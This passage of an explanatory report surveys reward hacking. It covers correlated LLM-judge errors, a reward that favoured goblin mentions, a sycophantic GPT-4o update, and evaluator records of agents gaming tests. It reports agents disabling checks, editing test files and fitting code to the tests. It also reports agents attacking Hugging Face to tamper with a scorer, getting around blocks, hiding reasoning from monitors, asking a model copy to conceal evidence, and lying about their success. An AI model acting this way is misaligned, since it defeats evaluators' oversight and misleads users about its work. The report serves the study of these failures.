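| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | About 0.2 | 3.5 |

In the study of nine judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Panels can still be worthwhile, since the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better together than any one of them alone.

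The studies disagree about how much it helps to choose judges from different model families. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that none of model family, prompt style or training seed was a simple explanation for the shared errors. Even at a correlation of 0.34, a panel of three is equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges, and adding more judges could raise this to at most about 2.9.

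Suppose two judges each accept 10% of bad answers. If their errors on those answers are unrelated, 1% of bad answers pass both judges. If the errors have a correlation of 0.34, about 4% pass both, so each judge accepts roughly two in five of the bad answers that the other accepts.

Training may select answers for which this proportion is quite different. Most of the attacks that Bukharin and colleagues found on reward models did not transfer well to others, so a panel would probably catch exploits of that kind. But the patterns that the Llama model discovered worked on more than one strong judge. If every member of a panel accepted such a pattern, the panel would score the exploit as an improvement.

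Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the panel shares errors with the training judges. Their measure counts a credit as wrong only if all three panel members reject it, so it misses any error that even one member shares with a training judge. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B make a similar mix of errors, so some sharing is plausible.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce exploitation, also compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another family. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge shifts its scores by a constant, so it can neither create nor hide a growing difference between the two judges' scores. This is true if a judge is equally generous to every answer. But suppose both judges give an extra point for every hundred words. If training makes answers 300 words longer without improving them, both scores rise by three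 points and the difference between them stays the same.

Wang and colleagues may have observed a shared preference of this kind. Their instruction-following model that learned to praise itself did much worse at following instructions, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, compared with 8.5 for the model trained on the clean score. They suggest that the grader may have rewarded the self-praise. But the health model that learned self-praise did worse on Arena-Hard, so the evidence is mixed.

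### Listing what is wrong with a checker

A gap in a formal specification usually has a definite cause that a person can fix after noticing it, as the programmer did with sorting. Unless the checker has a bug, its result for a given design also doesn't depend on how the design is presented.

Learned judges, by contrast, may notice an omission that nobody listed, but developers can't list all of the judges' own errors either. Developers who learn that a judge accepts "{" can train it to reject that symbol, but they can't inspect the judge to confirm that it now rejects every empty answer. They also can't infer much from similar judges. Huang and colleagues tried an attack called "answer explanation" on five sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5. It succeeded 12.5% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters, 7.6% with 7 billion, never with 14 billion, 16.6% with 32 billion and never with 72 billion.

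Grading with a rubric has both kinds of fault. Anyone can read a rubric, see that it hardly penalises false claims, and add a criterion. But the judge still has to apply the new criterion, and may accept an answer that meets only half of it.

A designer can use a learned judge to look for missing conditions while a formal checker guides the search. If the loop returns a useless program, the judge can flag it, and the designer can add the condition that would have ruled it out. The judge's errors matter less here because the search did not select the program for its ability to fool the judge. But if the designer keeps rerunning the loop until the judge approves, the judge becomes part of the checker and its errors matter more.

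## Observations of frontier models in training and testing

Researchers who plant a bias in a judge know from the start what training will wrongly reward, but developers of commercial models usually notice odd behaviour first and have to work back to its cause. The fault may lie in the checker, if it rewards something nobody wanted; in the intent, if the people in charge asked for the wrong thing; or in how the model generalises, if it applies a habit from training where nobody meant it to. A single incident can involve more than one of these faults.

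### A reward that favoured goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increase did not seem especially alarming until GPT-5.4 mentioned such creatures even more often.

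ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward signal. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the signal gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

The faulty checker therefore started the habit, but generalisation spread it. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet mentions of creatures such as goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse some of a model's answers as training examples, so a rewarded habit can enter the training data and become more common. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions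 of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Such a filter can remove too much, since most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. It had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction told GPT-5.5 not to mention six named creatures "or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. The general phrase covers other creatures that the six names alone would have missed. But the instruction only suppresses the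 habit where it applies, and OpenAI published a command for removing the instruction. The company's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after it fixed the cause.

This habit was easy to measure by counting uses of the word "goblin". If a reward favoured overconfident explanations, the resulting habit would be harder to measure because there would be no single word to search for.

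### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt by 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why an update made the model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

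For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and user ratings have 0.3, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.62. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65, although neither signal has become less accurate.

OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, but its release checks did not enforce them. None of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and the tests that OpenAI did run generally looked good. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just begun using as a reward in training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in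 such a trial whether or not its answers were better.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision itself is closer to a fault of intent, since the company treated users' approval as what it wanted when the evidence conflicted.

Restoring the old version removed the faulty model but did not correct the reward. OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. It later said it would add sycophancy tests, let behavioural problems block a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. A sycophancy test can catch a repeat of this fault, but catching an unfamiliar one would still depend on somebody noticing that the model felt wrong and on the company listening.

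### Cheating on tests of agents

Outside evaluators rarely see a model's training, but they can examine the model's behavior in their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched its old test records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who describe the project, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. CAISI's *Background* adds that only the evaluator's intent matters. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or understanding that it has done anything wrong.

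CAISI had language models read the records and rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence that cheating had occurred. CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful case. The percentages below are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed some cases.

| Test | How the agent succeeded | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (find a secret string by hacking) | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
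| SWE-bench Verified (repair a program) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploit a particular weakness) | Overwhelmed the server instead | 4.8% |

The CVE-Bench cases are ordinary gaps between what the checker accepts and what the designer wants. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that exploited a weakness and made the server loop forever. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding. The checker tested only whether the server was unresponsive, so it counted this as success.

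Copying a later version of a program is different, because the copied repair may be good. It might satisfy a maintainer who only wanted the fault fixed, but it doesn't show an evaluator whether the agent could have fixed it alone.

There are also differences between models that the averages don't show. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had fitted its solutions to the tests on five of 498 SWE-bench tasks (1%), while the other four models had no such solutions. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models examined on Cybench tried to guess a secret string at least once, and none ever guessed right. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench, but the scoring system restores those files before grading. A low rate of successful cheating may therefore be due more to how well the checker is built than to the model's good behavior.

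Rates from different tests can differ widely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports on the software company Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An auditor model judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer. The audit used a different model, benchmark and detection method from CAISI's, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

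Removing one source of answers may only lead a model to search for another. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

### Asking for the intended method

An evaluator can also state the intent in the instructions. METR tried this in its June 2025 report on reward hacking, and Rogero reproduces the results for one task:

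| Addition to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Rogero's table doesn't give the number of attempts. If there were 20 for each version, the difference between 80% and 95% would be three attempts, which could easily be chance, so the result is weak evidence that asking for the intended method makes hacking worse. It is much stronger evidence that asking did not solve the problem, since the rate stayed at 70% or more with every version.

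The tasks had gaps in their checkers, and the models used them despite the added instruction "Do not cheat." That instruction is somewhat vague, but vagueness cannot fully explain these results, since a model that rewrites the scoring code is unlikely to be doing what the designer intended. The models may have behaved this way because training had rewarded passing the grader's checks more consistently than obeying such requests.

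A later study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives this some support. As Rogero describes it, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model different beliefs about what users, developers and the grader preferred, then observed what it did when those preferences conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and this tendency grew as training progressed.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

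Cheating can make a test of ability almost unusable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

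| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out cheating attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the time horizon.

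METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond others in software and research tasks. The gaps were in METR's own test environments, though METR adds that its prompts and task wording may also affect how often models cheat. OpenAI also acknowledges cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its report on GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World.

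### When the scorer becomes the target

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

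The agents were thus looking for weaknesses in the checker that judged their work. Such a weakness can explain why cheating might be rewarded, but not why the agents attacked another company to look for one. The attack was a failure of generalisation, and it also required a failure of containment. The investigators' report doesn't assess the containment, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

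Rogero writes that OpenAI had found its models misusing an internal system earlier that month. The company withdrew the models' access and fixed the weaknesses they had exploited, but continued training. Within days, the models found another way to use the same system. The fixes blocked specific methods without removing whatever tendency had led the models to look for them.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a milder case. Somebody had accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that it had no solution. A counterexample loop would have reported that no solution existed. The model under test instead ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

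### Rates across model generations

Some published rates of cheating have fallen. Anthropic gives its Claude models programming tasks that they can pass only by cheating, both with and without an instruction not to hack. It also runs a similar test in which the model operates a computer through its screen. The figures below come from two summaries of Anthropic's reports, *Reward Hacking* and an article by AllThings.How.

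| Model | Programming | Programming, told not to hack | Computer use | Computer use, told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | – | – |

On programming tasks, Opus 4.7 hacked as often as Opus 4.6 by default but only a third as often when told not to. It apparently followed the instruction better but was no less inclined to cheat without it. In the computer-use test, Opus 4.6 hacked more often when told not to, as in METR's result with an instruction to use the designer's intended methods. Mythos Preview did not show this increase.

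The programming figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which would be consistent with 40 attempts each. If so, the fall from 45% to 37.5% without the instruction is a difference of only three attempts, while the fall from 37.5% to 12.5% with the instruction is a difference of ten, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

AISI used a language model to search cybersecurity test records for actions that broke the rules or went beyond the task. Every model it examined attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates based on 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear trend, and concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal, not just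 how capable a model is.

Comparisons across companies don't settle the question either. According to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same trend, except for Claude models, while SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less. Results on one benchmark also suggested that models that behave well on standard tasks may resume cheating on harder versions. If cheating falls on a fixed set of tasks, the reason could therefore be that the tasks have become easy enough for models to solve honestly. Anthropic's impossible tasks avoid this problem because even more capable models cannot pass them honestly.

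### Fewer exploits or less visible ones

Evaluators can count only the cheating they detect. If a model cheats in a fraction h of its attempts and the evaluator detects a fraction s of these, the reported rate is

h · s.

If one model cheats 10% of the time and the evaluator catches 90% of those cases, the reported rate is 9%. If its successor cheats 15% of the time and the evaluator catches 30%, the reported rate is 4.5%. Reported cheating has halved although actual cheating has increased by half. Conversely, better detection can make an unchanged model look worse.

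AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much the monitor missed. This check is useful but leaves out any kind of cheating that neither people nor the monitor recognise. Asking the models about their behaviour was unreliable, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely believed the action was permissible.

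Models' written reasoning reveals cheating only some of the time. AISI found that it often didn't mention the cheating. In another benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. Rogero also reports that if developers penalise signs of hacking in the written reasoning, a model may learn to conceal its reasoning and continue to hack.

METR finds the overt misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because a company able to detect these faults would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. OpenAI had refrained from training against the model's written reasoning, monitored its internal use, and told METR about incidents. If later models show far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal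 evidence of misbehaviour.

This argument makes a falling rate hard to interpret, but the fall is still some evidence of improvement. It is more convincing if the same monitor still catches planted examples and an independent test shows the same improvement. It is less convincing if the developers trained the model on the monitor's verdicts, since that training could have reduced h, s or both.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol seldom wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, and did so far less often than GPT-5.5. It may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without writing it down. METR, which tested the same model, observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment, so the lack of such statements is poor evidence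 that the model was unaware.

Training can also remove bad behaviour only where people look for it. Rogero describes an experiment in which Anthropic found that learning to reward hack made a model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Anthropic had more success when it told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that hacking did not teach it to disobey. This changes what the model learns from a gap in the checker, but leaves the gap open. Later work found that this remedy also has weaknesses.

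Companies as well as monitors affect what reaches the public. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review concerned confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. Four companies gave METR access to their internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Until they approved disclosures, the companies could withdraw without public notice, and they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly supported nor important to its assessment.

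Other choices raise reported rates. Evaluators often use very hard or impossible tasks, where honest work scores poorly, and a striking failure attracts more attention than an uneventful test. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on one programming task. That task is an extreme case, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

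Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce that searched real programming sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the review of their work. The study found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases. The users weren't testing the agents, so the result doesn't depend on artificial tasks, but it does depend on what the researchers could recognise in the transcripts.
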